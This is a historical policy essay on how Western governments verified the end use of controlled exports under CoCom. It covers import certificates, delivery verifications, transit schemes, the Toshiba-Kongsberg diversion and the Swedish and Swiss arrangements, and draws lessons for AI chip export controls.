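# End-use verification in Cold War technology trade and its lessons for AI chip exports

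## CoCom, the countries outside it, and what had to be verified

End-use verification is the documents, inspections and conditions an exporting government uses to check that a controlled good stays with the approved buyer and serves the approved purpose. Western governments developed much of this practice during the Cold War, when they wanted to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its allies but still sell it to most of the rest of the world. They coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that operated in Paris until 1994. Governments now face the same problem with the chips used to train and run AI models. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, trace many of CoCom's failures to its inability to track goods once they left the factory, and favour a registry of AI chips for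 that reason.

### Why the allies controlled civilian goods

Dual-use goods, such as jet engines and computers, have both civilian and military uses. Restricting their sale to the Soviet Union was harder to justify than restricting weapons, and part of the justification came from the Second World War. Until 1940 the US government had no legal power to stop peacetime sales of militarily useful goods, and American firms could sell almost anything to Japan and Germany. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, report in *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) that speakers in the 1949 congressional debate on export controls recalled how Japan had used American goods against Americans.

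By the early 1950s NATO governments had concluded that they could not match the Soviet side's numbers of troops and weapons, so they chose to rely on better technology. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that an alliance that depends on a technological lead has to keep producing advances and keep the adversary from getting them. On that reasoning, a machine tool that helped a Soviet factory catch up was a military concern even if the factory made tractors.

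The allies had far more trade at stake than the United States did. American exports to Eastern Europe were worth $6 million in 1954, according to *The Consultative Group* (1955), an interagency review of trade controls by the CFEP Drafting Group. Western Europe's exports to the same countries came to about $974 million that year, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. European governments agreed to withhold goods of direct military importance, but generally did not accept that they should also withhold goods basic to Soviet industry. This disagreement lasted throughout CoCom's history.

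### How CoCom worked

Officials from the United States and several West European countries met informally in Paris in October 1949, and by early 1950 they had a standing committee, CoCom. No treaty created it, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their understanding in writing. The US government kept CoCom's existence secret until 1953, and the members never published its control lists. Casey (2023) notes in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, that secrecy probably helped, because some European governments might have been unable to join a public arrangement and Moscow had less to retaliate against. CoCom grew from seven members to fifteen by 1953 and eventually to seventeen, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

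The members agreed which countries to proscribe (chiefly the Soviet Union, its allies and China) and kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list, and an industrial list of dual-use goods. Nearly all disputes concerned the industrial list, which for decades had three grades. Members embargoed goods in the top grade, sold those in the middle grade up to fixed quantities, and could sell those in the lowest grade if the exporting government monitored their end use and reported the sale to CoCom. End-use verification was therefore part of the design from early on, but members were slow to do their share. *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a companion study by the same CFEP Drafting Group, criticized inadequate reporting on the two lower grades. The embargo list grew from 86 items in late 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by mid-1958.

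CoCom decided everything by consensus, so any one member could block a change to the lists or an individual sale. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed machine to a proscribed country applied to its own government, which could forward the request to CoCom in Paris. Delegates there met weekly to consider these exceptions. American officials weighed the machine's technical specifications, the proposed user and use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing from outside CoCom. The members approved most requests. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The United States was also the slowest member to answer. The rules allowed 18 days for a decision, with extensions, but a presidential task force found that the need for CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in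 1979, the members stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish, so enforcement depended on each member's laws and officials. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machining equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. According to Galeev and Sastry, Norway's trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's had recorded the machines as older models outside the CoCom lists. Both descriptions were false, and the deception did not require a third party.

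When the Soviet Union collapsed, European members lost interest in the embargo, and many saw it as an obstacle to trade with Russia. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Two years later, many of its former members helped set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no list of target countries and does not let members veto each other's sales.

### Leaks through third countries

A third country was neither a CoCom member nor on CoCom's list of proscribed destinations. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality, and Yugoslavia, India and Singapore stayed out for other reasons.

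A controlled good could reach the Soviet bloc through such a country in a perfectly ordinary way. A West German firm sells a machine to a trading company in a neutral port. The sale is legal, and the German government licenses it. The trading company then sells the machine on to Czechoslovakia, and if the neutral country has no law against that, nobody there has committed an offence. German customs officers have no authority in the port, and they may never learn that the machine has left. The CFEP Drafting Group described a sizeable class of professional East–West traders who knew this business well. Its members cited a study which found that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper had reached the bloc in 1951 in spite of the controls. (The figure covers every route, so it does not show how much went by way of third countries.)

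Third countries could also make the goods themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment named Sweden and Switzerland as major alternative sources of some products on the CoCom lists. Both cooperated with CoCom informally and somewhat unpredictably, since neither wanted to make a formal commitment or a sale that would cause a serious confrontation. By the 1980s, newly industrialising countries had also become alternative sources. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), CoCom then faced a choice between decontrolling whatever outsiders also made and bringing the outsiders into the control process.

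Verification fell heavily on countries that were not the target of the embargo. CoCom's principle was that the exporting country was mainly responsible for its goods, and American officials in 1955 thought end-use checks were most important when the buyer was in a non-member country with busy transit ports. A buyer in a neutral country, even one with no military connections, could therefore face questions that a buyer in a member country such as Belgium did not. Governments also asked importing states to vouch for shipments through import certificates and delivery verifications.

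### Location, user and use

An export licence usually specifies where the good will be, who will have it and what they will do with it. People often call checking any of these "end-use" verification, but evidence for one can be useless for checking another.

Take a large computer that an American firm sells to a weather institute in a neutral country. The licence allows the institute to run it in its own building, for forecasting. An inspector who visits and matches the serial number has confirmed the location. To confirm the user, the inspector would have to know who submits the jobs, which means looking at accounts and access records, including any connections from outside. To confirm the use, someone would have to understand the programs themselves. Each condition can fail while the others hold:

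| What happens | Location | User | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The institute moves the computer to another of its sites without permission and goes on forecasting | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| An air force unit runs weather forecasts on it over a telephone line | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The institute's own staff run missile calculations on it | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The serial-number check detects only the first of these, which is probably the least harmful.

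American experience with high-performance computers in the 1990s supports this. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that visits after delivery showed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. A year later GAO said that inspectors also checked use as far as was practical. A "favourable" result in that programme meant that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence. The visits were still of some use, since one found a possible diversion of two computers to a military user.

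Equipment can also be used as declared while its products go to the military. In the 1970s Western companies built the Soviet Union a complete truck factory on the Kama River. Wallerstein and Snyder report evidence that Soviet forces used its trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan. An inspector at the plant would presumably have found the expected machines there, making trucks.

How hard verification is depends on the good. The National Academies used the term "high walls" for items that governments can realistically track one by one. Such items are large and complex, their makers build and maintain them individually, they keep internal records of their own performance, and the vendor stays involved in repair and resale. A supercomputer fits that description well, but a crate of memory chips does not fit it at all, and even verifying the location of such goods is difficult.

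### Access and friction

An exporting government that cannot see what happens after delivery must either trust the buyer or refuse the sale. With reliable verification, it can instead sell and then check how the goods are used. The US Commerce Department made a more modest version of this argument in 2004, when it told GAO that visits after shipment strengthen assurance that buyers keep to their licences. CoCom's surveillance grade followed the same logic, letting members sell on condition that they monitored the goods.

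Buyers and their governments found the checks intrusive. The CFEP Drafting Group recorded that some countries regarded inquiries by American diplomats as an invasion of sovereignty, or even as commercial espionage. The group also thought the complaints might be exaggerated, because only one American penalty against a foreign national had caused a real diplomatic dispute.

The other objection came from people who wanted tighter controls. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, advised against end-use statements and safeguards wherever the government needed a high degree of certainty that no diversion would occur. The task force worried most about design and manufacturing know-how, which nobody can take back once a foreign engineer has learned it. It objected less to such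 conditions on finished products, allowing that they "may have some face value" if the government could also punish violations. For neutral countries, it recommended releasing only the technology that the United States would be willing to give communist countries directly, so a Swedish firm could not have gained access to more technology by accepting inspections.

The sceptics' objection matters to buyers too. A check that the seller believes is easy to defeat gives the seller no reason to sell, so the buyer may put up with the intrusion and still be refused.

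Whether a given check helped or hurt the buyer depends on what would have happened without it. Verification widened access if the seller would otherwise have refused, but only added friction if the buyer could have made an ordinary purchase from the same seller or a competitor with an equivalent product. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose the good is worth *V* to the buyer, the checks reduce that value by *c* through delay, staff time and lost independence, and the seller would refuse with probability *p* without checks but always sell with them. The buyer then gets *V* − *c* with checks and an expected (1 − *p*)*V* without them, so verification leaves the buyer better off when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If the checks take away a tenth of the good's value, for example, the buyer gains from them when the chance of refusal without them is above one in ten.

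A neutral government could fairly object that the exporters themselves created the risk of refusal, so a licence granted in return for inspection is a poor gain. The test does not address that objection, because it takes the controls as given and measures only whether verification reduced or increased their burden on the country concerned.

The hard part is estimating *p*, which differed a great deal between sellers. By 1991, according to the National Academies, most CoCom members rarely restricted sales of controlled dual-use goods to third countries, apart from items that raised proliferation concerns. A buyer who could shop in Paris or Tokyo could therefore often make an ordinary purchase there without an American inspection. The United States was stricter. From January 1985 the Defense Department reviewed licences for certain goods going to 15 non-communist destinations where it saw a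 high risk of diversion. A buyer there who needed something only an American firm made had more reason to expect a refusal.

Approval rates are a poor guide to this. CoCom turned down few requests for sales to the bloc in the 1970s, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that governments often didn't submit difficult cases to the committee, so those cases never counted as refusals. Better evidence would be an earlier refusal of the same good to the same buyer, a written policy against the sale, or a rival supplier offering a comparable machine with fewer conditions.

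## Import certificates, delivery verifications and end-use certificates

In its first two years CoCom paid little attention to how its members enforced the lists, because each government assumed that the others could control their own exports. The trouble was that an exporting government knew little about foreign buyers. A licensing officer in Washington could not easily tell whether a firm in Copenhagen wanted ball bearings for its own factory or for a customer in Warsaw, and only Danish officials had legal authority over that firm. The import certificate and delivery verification procedure (IC/DV) brought those officials into the transaction. They recorded the buyer's promise before the sale and confirmed the arrival of the goods after it. The CFEP Drafting Group dated its adoption to early 1951. (The chairman of CoCom's enforcement sub-committee later gave the year as 1952, which may be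 when members began to use it widely.)

### One shipment, from promise to arrival

Suppose that in 1958 an American firm sells ball bearings to a machine builder in Copenhagen. The buyer first asks the Danish government for an import certificate, which names the goods and the American supplier and includes the buyer's promise not to re-export or divert the shipment without Danish approval. Danish officials stamp the certificate and send a copy to their American counterparts, while the buyer mails the original to the supplier. According to the National Academies' *Glossary* of export control terms, the government certifies only that the buyer has made the promise, not that the buyer will keep it. Enforcing the promise also depended on each country's laws, and the CFEP group thought most members' laws were much less useful for this than American law.

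The supplier attached the certificate to an application for an export licence. The Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955), written for visiting foreign officials, describes the next steps. Clerks checked the names on the application against a list of people barred from exporting. A single officer handled all applications for ball bearings. Besides the certificate, the officer might have a signed statement from the buyer about how it would use or distribute the goods, commercial files on both firms, and sometimes a reply to a cable sent to the American embassy. Other officials then reviewed the decision, and the licence was typed on forgery-proof paper in specially designed type. The department settled about 95 per cent of applications within two weeks, though a few that required inquiries abroad took months.

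At the port, a customs examiner compares the exporter's declaration with the licence, and an inspector on the dock compares the packages with the declaration. The bill of lading carries a notice that American law prohibits diversion. When the ship reaches Copenhagen, Danish customs officers issue a delivery verification, which certifies that the bearings have entered the country. From September 1958 the Danish form required the importer to repeat the specification on the import certificate, so that officials could compare the two.

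The delivery verification tells the Americans that the bearings have arrived and come under Danish export control. If the buyer now tries to sell them to Poland, Danish officials have to stop the sale. The American officer's file then contains the following evidence:

| Document | Who issues it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import certificate | The buyer's government, before the sale | A named buyer has promised its own government not to re-export without permission | Whether the buyer will keep the promise |
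| End-use statement | The buyer | What the buyer says the goods are for | Whether that is true |
| Export licence | The seller's government | The seller may ship the described goods to this buyer | Whether the crates hold what the seller described |
| Delivery verification | The buyer's government, after arrival | The goods entered the country | Where they go next, who uses them and for what |

Of the three documents, only the end-use certificate covers how the goods will be used, and the buyer writes it. CoCom's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1959) records a discussion of a case in which traders had diverted tantalum, molybdenum and nickel alloy wire. The German delegate remarked that proof of arrival did not necessarily mean that the goods would be consumed locally, and wanted closer scrutiny of the end use.

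Goods could be diverted even when the documents were genuine. According to CoCom's *Record of Discussion on Oral Report by the Chairman of the Sub-Committee* (1959), the Germans reported diversions from Austria after the Austrian authorities had issued both import certificates and delivery verifications. The chairman did not think the Austrians were acting in bad faith. They used the system a good deal, but their treaty with the Soviet Union sometimes prevented them from refusing an export or stopping goods in transit. An exporting government that accepted an Austrian certificate was therefore relying on Austria's legal ability to stop the goods as well as on its honesty.

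### Forged certificates, and genuine ones in the wrong hands

In the early years, traders forged import certificates to obtain export licences. Importing governments therefore began sending a copy of the certificate directly to the exporting government, so that a licensing officer could detect a forgery when no matching copy arrived. By 1955 the CFEP group believed that this change, with some others, had substantially eliminated forgery. It was probably a better safeguard than inspecting the certificate itself. Nineteen American field offices could issue import certificates, for example, so a foreign officer had little chance of recognising every signature, and American officials told their allies to look at the seal.

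Governments did not always send these copies. Members agreed in 1958 that when one of their importers bought from a non-member country, they should send a copy to that country's licensing office, but Belgium and West Germany were doing this only for some countries. CoCom's *Memorandum by the Belgian Delegation* (1959) gives the Belgian list, which includes Austria, Chile, Mexico and Peru but not Yugoslavia, Sweden or Switzerland.

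In the spring of 1959, Turkey licensed the export of about 6,700 tons of boracite, a boron mineral, to Greece, a fellow member state, on the strength of an import certificate in the name of the Bank of Greece. The certificate was presumably false. The trader had originally proposed to send the mineral on to Yugoslavia and never met the Greek government's conditions for a certificate, which included a Yugoslav import certificate and proof of arrival within two months. The Greek vessel *Martha* had already sailed when a telegram warned the Turkish authorities that the deal was fraudulent, and nobody could trace the Greek importer's exact address. Because the ship was still within reach of Greek orders, the Greek government could order it back to Piraeus, at the risk of a claim for damages.

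Genuine certificates could also be misused. The German delegate described how an importer could obtain a certificate for an honest purchase, buy the same quantity of the same goods in the same country for a different destination, and use the certificate to cover the illegal deal. No delivery verification would arrive, but by the time anyone noticed, the goods would be gone. In general, delivery verification can expose a diversion and so deter later ones, but it comes too late to prevent the diversion it exposes. Members responded by asking importers to return unused certificates, and in 1959 they agreed that a government refusing a licence would tell the government that had issued the certificate.

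Some certificates covered goods that the buyer did not intend to bring home. Officials stamped these with a triangle, which meant that the goods could go elsewhere only with the certifying government's approval. In one case British officials issued a triangle certificate for roller bearings bound for Switzerland, then became suspicious and asked for a Swiss certificate. When the trader could not supply one, they refused permission to ship, but they could not get their own certificate back from Italy. It reached American exporters, and American officials mistakenly licensed the sale, apparently treating the certificate as the further approval it required. The bearings went to Naples, then Rotterdam, then China. The United States still uses the triangle, and *U.S. Import Certificate and Delivery Verification Procedure*, the current rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security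 (BIS), warns that the symbol does not by itself authorise a transfer to a foreign consignee.

Matching the papers was difficult because licensing offices described goods in the language of CoCom's lists, while customs officers often used the wording of the customs tariff. The two documents for one shipment could therefore appear to describe different goods. The German delegate suggested using an extra copy of the import certificate as the delivery verification. The British added invoice numbers to theirs, and the chairman objected that firms would have to supply more documents. He said several times that controls should burden business as little as possible.

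The same concern applied to certificates that covered many shipments. CoCom's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959) explains that the United States accepted import certificates with no limit on quantity, normally valid for six months, and recorded each licence issued against them on an accounting sheet. American officials saw no danger in this. But an unlimited certificate removes one of the procedure's better safeguards, a government's advance knowledge of how much its importer has asked for.

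### Goods in transit

IC/DV depends on the goods entering the buyer's country. Suppose the bearings for Copenhagen land at Rotterdam instead, and a forwarding agent there orders them sent to the Polish port of Gdynia. No Dutch importer has promised anything, because the bearings never enter the Dutch economy. Until the mid-1950s most members had no agreed basis for stopping such a shipment, although Britain had licensed transshipments since November 1951.

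Under the transit authorization certificate scheme, which CoCom members put into effect in January 1955, officials in a transit country would let embargoed goods from another participating country continue to the Soviet bloc only if the government of origin had certified that it intended them to go there. If American bearings were passing through the Netherlands to the bloc, for example, Dutch customs officers would ask for an American certificate and hold the bearings if there was none. The scheme covered munitions, atomic energy items and the top grade of the industrial list. The Dutch would not accept transshipment controls until Britain agreed to stop its residents from arranging such deals abroad, which Britain did in connection with the 1954 cut in the embargo lists.

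By late 1958 members reported no forged transit certificates, and the sub-committee's chairman credited the scheme with an important drop in illegal traffic. These officials ran the scheme themselves and could count only the cases they knew about, but they openly acknowledged its gaps. In one case traders sent borax, a boron salt, from West Germany to Switzerland and then back through West Germany to the Soviet zone. The Germans explained that the scheme applied only when the journey was broken, and that this borax had stayed in a sealed railway wagon throughout. They had begun noting the numbers of wagons that carried certain strategic goods, which worked for German wagons but was difficult for the shared "Europ" ones.

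The scheme also depended on the country of origin. Argentina took part in IC/DV and promised not to sell borax to the bloc, but it did not issue transit certificates. In 1958 traders obtained an Argentine licence to send 1,000 tons to the Netherlands but loaded it on a Polish ship bound for Gdynia, and the borax went on from there to China. A Belgian firm financed the deal through a company in Liechtenstein. Port authorities in member countries had no legal grounds to intervene against such cargoes in transit.

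An estimated 80,000 tons of embargoed copper reached the bloc in 1951, the year CoCom adopted IC/DV and four years before the transit certificate. The estimate is therefore evidence of the problem the paperwork was meant to solve, but a poor test of whether it worked. American customs officers made 272 seizures of illegal shipments in eleven months that year, according to *U.S. Mechanisms for the Control of Exports* (1952), a government note on controls over trade with China. But copper could be shipped from many places outside their reach. Even in 1955, Chile applied IC/DV to only some of its copper exports, and in Mexico the CFEP group named just one participating company. Officials reported an improvement in 1958 based on their impression that illegal transactions had fallen, but there was no later tonnage to compare with the copper estimate.

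### Yugoslavia, 1957 to 1960

American policy treated Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow in 1948, differently from the Soviet bloc. The Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated foreign policy between agencies under Eisenhower, listed as a short-term objective an independent Yugoslavia able to withstand Soviet political and economic pressure. Refusing to trade would have worked against that objective, while selling freely risked supplying the bloc through Yugoslav ports.

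Late in 1957, American officials saw signs that two shipments of American borax intended for Yugoslavia had gone on to the Soviet bloc. CoCom embargoed borax, although it has everyday uses in glass and detergents. Shipments of it are also hard to verify, because one batch of powder looks much like another and has no serial number for an inspector to check.

CoCom's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on Yugoslav Trade Controls and Documentation* (1960) gives the American account of talks that the American embassy in Belgrade opened and that lasted many months. The United States wanted an assurance that Yugoslavs would not re-export American goods in violation of American rules, along with a more meaningful end-use certificate. It asked for duplicates of those certificates to guard against forgery, delivery verifications on request, and more cooperation with checks by embassy staff.

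The Yugoslav Federal Chamber of Foreign Commerce issued the end-use certificate. Its English version promised that the goods would be used in Yugoslavia and not "reexported without end-use certificate". On a natural reading, the last three words let a trader re-export the goods after obtaining another such certificate. The German version was more precise. The Yugoslavs said their controls had been equally strict whatever the language, but they agreed to strike out the three words, have an official initial the deletion, and omit them from the next printing.

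They would not supply duplicates. Their stated reason was that the Chamber used special watermarked paper that they believed was hard to copy or alter. On other points they gave way:

- The Chamber's secretary general, named Barbalic, would personally examine each application for a certificate and question the end user if the goods aroused suspicion.
- The Chamber would issue delivery verifications on request, for selected shipments.
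- The Chamber would make physical checks on end use when asked.
- Nobody would re-export American goods without approval from the US Department of Commerce.

The last of these gave Washington a formal say over goods already in Yugoslavia, which was a considerable concession from a nonaligned government. However, the Yugoslavs still carried out the inspections, and the Chamber issued the certificates, confirmed deliveries and checked the users. To verify a delivery, the Chamber wrote a letter stating that it was satisfied, based on documents submitted by the enterprise, that the goods had arrived. In Denmark, by contrast, a customs officer certified the goods' entry at the border.

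Other CoCom members had required less. At the November 1958 meeting, the American delegate complained that his authorities had tried for many months to obtain delivery verifications from Yugoslavia and had held up some consignments until they received assurances. The German delegate replied that his government had been receiving them since the beginning of 1957. It requested them only for important goods, such as borax and copper, and found the wording satisfactory. The French had obtained one for borax. The British found nothing suspicious in their own trade with Yugoslavia, but by the following May they were complaining that the certificates' guarantees were inadequate.

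The delegates' different experiences suggest that the effect of verification on Yugoslavia's access depended on whether the goods were available elsewhere. The suspended consignments show that some American goods would not have been delivered without better paperwork. Once the new procedure was in place, the United States required a delivery verification for every shipment of embargoed items and treated the Yugoslav documents as a condition of licensing. The agreement probably kept trade in those goods open, but it gave buyers who could get the same material from West Germany little except a reason to buy there. It is unclear how many American licences depended on the new documents, so any estimate of the gain is a guess.

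Yugoslavia's treatment also looks odd beside Poland's. In July 1959, around the time the revised procedures took effect, CoCom's *United States Memorandum Concerning the Export to Poland of Boron Materials* (1959) presented an application to sell a Polish buyer 100 tons of refined borax and 1,400 tons of another boron material. The request for Poland, a proscribed country, went openly through CoCom's exceptions process, while Yugoslavia, which was not proscribed, was promising not to pass similar material on.

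The American delegation reported the results to CoCom in February 1960. It knew of no diversion of American shipments from Yugoslavia since the summer of 1959, but said it did not yet have enough experience to judge whether the documents provided the desired security. Someone had also apparently forged a Yugoslav end-use certificate covering 10,000 tons of Turkish boracite, and the Yugoslavs said they were referring the case to the international police in Paris. The forgery would have been much easier to catch if the Chamber had sent Turkey duplicates of its certificates, which Belgrade had declined to provide to the Americans.

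Besides reviewing the documents, American officials checked whether the quantity in each application was reasonable for the Yugoslav economy, and inquired through the embassy when it was not. This check took little work and required nothing from the buyer. It would catch a country ordering far more borax than its industries could use, but not a trader who diverted a small part of a plausible order.

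### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the cases so far, traders mostly lied about where goods were going. When Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold goods to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, they declared the correct country but lied about what the goods were. IC/DV could do nothing about that, because it depends on a cooperating government in the receiving country.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) compares the declarations with the facts. The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, and the large trading house C. Itoh brokered the deal. CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes, meaning directions in which the machine can move the tool or the workpiece at once. Cutting the twisted blades of a ship's propeller smoothly takes many axes.

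| Goods | What the sellers declared | What they supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Toshiba machines, April 1981, $17.4 million | A simpler model with two axes, for a civilian electric power facility in Leningrad | Nine-axis machines able to shape propellers 30 feet across |
| Kongsberg controllers and software | Spare parts and controls for less sophisticated machinery at a civilian plant | Computers and programs for designing and making propellers |
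| Four more Toshiba machines, April 1983, $10.7 million | Drilling machines | Five-axis propeller milling machines |

The false specification won Toshiba a licence and also put the machines below the level at which Japan would have had to ask CoCom for an exception, so the other members had no chance to question the sale. Wrubel (1989) notes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that each member decided for itself whether to bring an export before the committee.

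Officials had long known about this weakness. In 1955 the CFEP group warned that a small technical difference could separate a controlled item from an uncontrolled one, and that the average enforcement official was not trained to recognise it. In 1958 the American delegate reported that some traders had shipped nickel and cobalt as "metalware". A customs inspector can catch that kind of misdescription by opening the crate. To catch Toshiba's, the inspector would have had to distinguish between models of a machine that stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes.

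Checks after delivery would have had a better chance of working, but the people with access worked for the sellers. Specialists installed the Norwegian computer equipment in the Leningrad factory, and the contract included a five-year service agreement. A vendor's continuing involvement helps with tracking only if the vendor is willing to report what its engineers find.

Accounts conflict on how it was discovered that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for cutting submarine propellers. In one, an employee of a small Japanese trading company involved in the sale tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually wrote to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. By then the first machines had been cutting propellers for some time. Japan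 barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty worth an estimated $100 million or more, and Norway closed the Kongsberg trading company and charged its manager.

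## Access in exchange for controls: neutral Europe and East Asia

An import certificate is only as reliable as the importing government's willingness to police its own traders. CoCom's members had agreed to do this, but countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, and later Singapore and South Korea, had not. The United States offered these countries access to controlled Western goods if they kept the goods out of the Soviet bloc and, usually, also limited sales of their own equivalent products. In the early 1950s American officials enforced these terms by withholding supplies, but by the 1980s they relied mainly on a promise of easier licensing.

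Inspecting imported goods could not show whether a country was meeting the condition about its own products. A Swiss factory might import an American grinding machine and then sell the similar Swiss-made machine it replaced to Czechoslovakia. An inspector would find the American machine in the right factory, doing the declared work, but the bloc would still have gained a grinding machine because of the American sale. For goods of primary strategic importance, the United States therefore asked West European governments to promise that neither the American goods nor identical ones would go to the bloc. According to *U.S. Mechanisms for the Control of Exports*, officials approved a sale without that promise only if they judged that it would give the United States a net security advantage.

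This was awkward for a neutral government. International law allowed it to trade with both sides, and the Swiss warned in 1949 that if their talks with the Americans became public, they would have to deny any intention of cooperating. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) explains why CoCom could not leave the neutrals alone. In the early 1950s, Czechoslovak officials tried hard to buy through Sweden and Switzerland what CoCom members had stopped selling, and European members did not want to embargo anything that a communist buyer could get in either country.

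### Sweden and its ball bearings

Nearly every machine with rotating parts, including tanks and aircraft engines, needs bearings, and the Swedish company SKF was a leading maker. In May 1950, according to the U.S. State Department (1950), Sweden was one of the few Western European countries whose trade with Eastern Europe, which included bearings, exceeded pre-war levels. *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a State Department paper written for the National Security Council in May 1951, lists practical reasons for Swedes to keep this trade going, including Polish coal and coke that Swedish industry could not do without, unsettled claims for nationalised Swedish property, and the wish not to worsen the military situation around the Baltic.

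In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union, and said it sold Swedish war materials only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. The United States also wanted limits on other Swedish-made goods, and began restricting and delaying sales of strategic materials to Sweden. Britain joined the talks, and in March 1951 the Foreign Office minister Kenneth Younger told the House of Commons that the government did not want other countries' actions to frustrate its export controls (Hansard 1951). By May, Swedish officials were promising not to export specific strategic items to the Soviet bloc, whatever their source. They gave these assurances while discussing pending American export licences, so Sweden was almost certainly offering them in return for the licences.

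In June 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official and later Secretary-General of the United Nations. Sweden gave a general assurance that American strategic goods would not go east, and said it would avoid selling its own there if possible. The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders for items on CoCom's lists unless the government approved the sale. According to Jensen-Eriksen, companies were to hide the real reason from customers and say they were short of capacity or raw materials.

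SKF, which had come under direct American pressure, restricted sales to the bloc more tightly than its competitors in CoCom countries. Polish buyers who failed to get bearings in Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and concluded that the Swedes had become "more Catholic than the Pope". Swedish cooperation did not end diversion. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American officials still complained that goods sent to Sweden went on to the bloc, and they approached many Swedish companies to stop them from reselling embargoed American electronics.

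### Switzerland and the Hotz-Linder agreement

Switzerland had a better system for controlling re-exports. The Swiss government forbade firms to re-export anything imported under its blue import certificate. The United States required the certificate for all exports to Switzerland, and CoCom's members agreed to require it for goods in the two higher grades of their industrial list. The Swiss also agreed to hold their own strategic exports to the bloc at the 1949–50 level, which they called *courant normal*, and Britain and France were satisfied with this arrangement.

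In May 1951, with the blue certificate already in use, the Americans were refusing to license any goods from List I, the embargoed grade, to Switzerland, except in certain pending cases where they had definite information that the Swiss were not exporting goods of that type. Switzerland received no direct American aid that Washington could cut, so restricting supplies was the obvious means of pressure. On 11 June the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, considered a decree to monitor Swiss exports. Dodis, the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, connects the decree with the agreement that followed.

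Harold Linder of the State Department came to Bern in early July. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), a telegram the American minister sent on Linder's behalf, gives his account of the opening offer. The Swiss put their trade with the bloc in the listed goods at about $5 million a year. They proposed to allow new orders up to the 1949–50 average and to complete existing contracts on top of that.

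Linder's team calculated that new orders would come to $5 million and deliveries under old contracts to about $6 million in 1951, so a "normal" year would be roughly double the level of 1949–50 and nearly four times the $3 million average of 1947–48. The quotas also included about $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds. Those would have been re-exports, which the Swiss system was supposed to prevent.

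The figures were also incomplete, since they covered 102 items that the United States, Britain and France had added to the list but left out the original List I. The Swiss blamed a misunderstanding. They had contacted about 900 firms to compile the numbers, and said the rest would take weeks. According to Patterson's next telegram, Linder replied that he could not "buy a horse when possible examine only its north end". He rejected normal trade and said the American objective was no quota at all. The Swiss answered that their certificates would stop re-exports, that neutrality required normal trade, and that an embargo was "impossible". Heinrich Homberger, who ran the main Swiss business federation, then asked what would happen to Swiss applications for American goods. Linder said he could not possibly recommend approving them in the circumstances. The American delegation was convinced that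 its firmness had shaken the Swiss.

Later that month the two sides reached an oral gentlemen's agreement, named after Linder and Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss government's Division of Commerce. Switzerland would reduce its exports of many strategic goods to *courant essentiel*, an essential level. These limits were somewhat looser than CoCom's. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo that the Swiss had avoided a formal treaty to preserve their neutrality on paper.

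The Swiss therefore regained normal access by cutting their own sales, which no certificate or inspection could have done. They already had a procedure for showing that American goods stayed in Switzerland, but that alone was not enough.

The cost of the cut was moderate. Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade fell from 8.5 per cent in 1947 to 5.7 per cent in 1950, 4.8 per cent in 1951 and 3.5 per cent in 1953, according to Klaus Ammann's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005). The agreement can explain only part of this decline, which was well under way before Linder arrived and was similar in other West European countries. Swiss exporters did not fill all of their essential quotas in 1952, though machine makers did lose business. When CoCom shortened its lists in 1954, the Swiss ended the agreement but continued to restrict exports, and the share had recovered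 only to 3.7 per cent a year later.

Private firms had a strong voice in the decision. Ammann describes Swiss trade policy as largely the work of the Division of Commerce and Homberger's federation, which were closely linked and exchanged staff. The choice between Eastern orders and American supplies therefore fell largely to people who stood to lose one or the other.

### Austria and Finland

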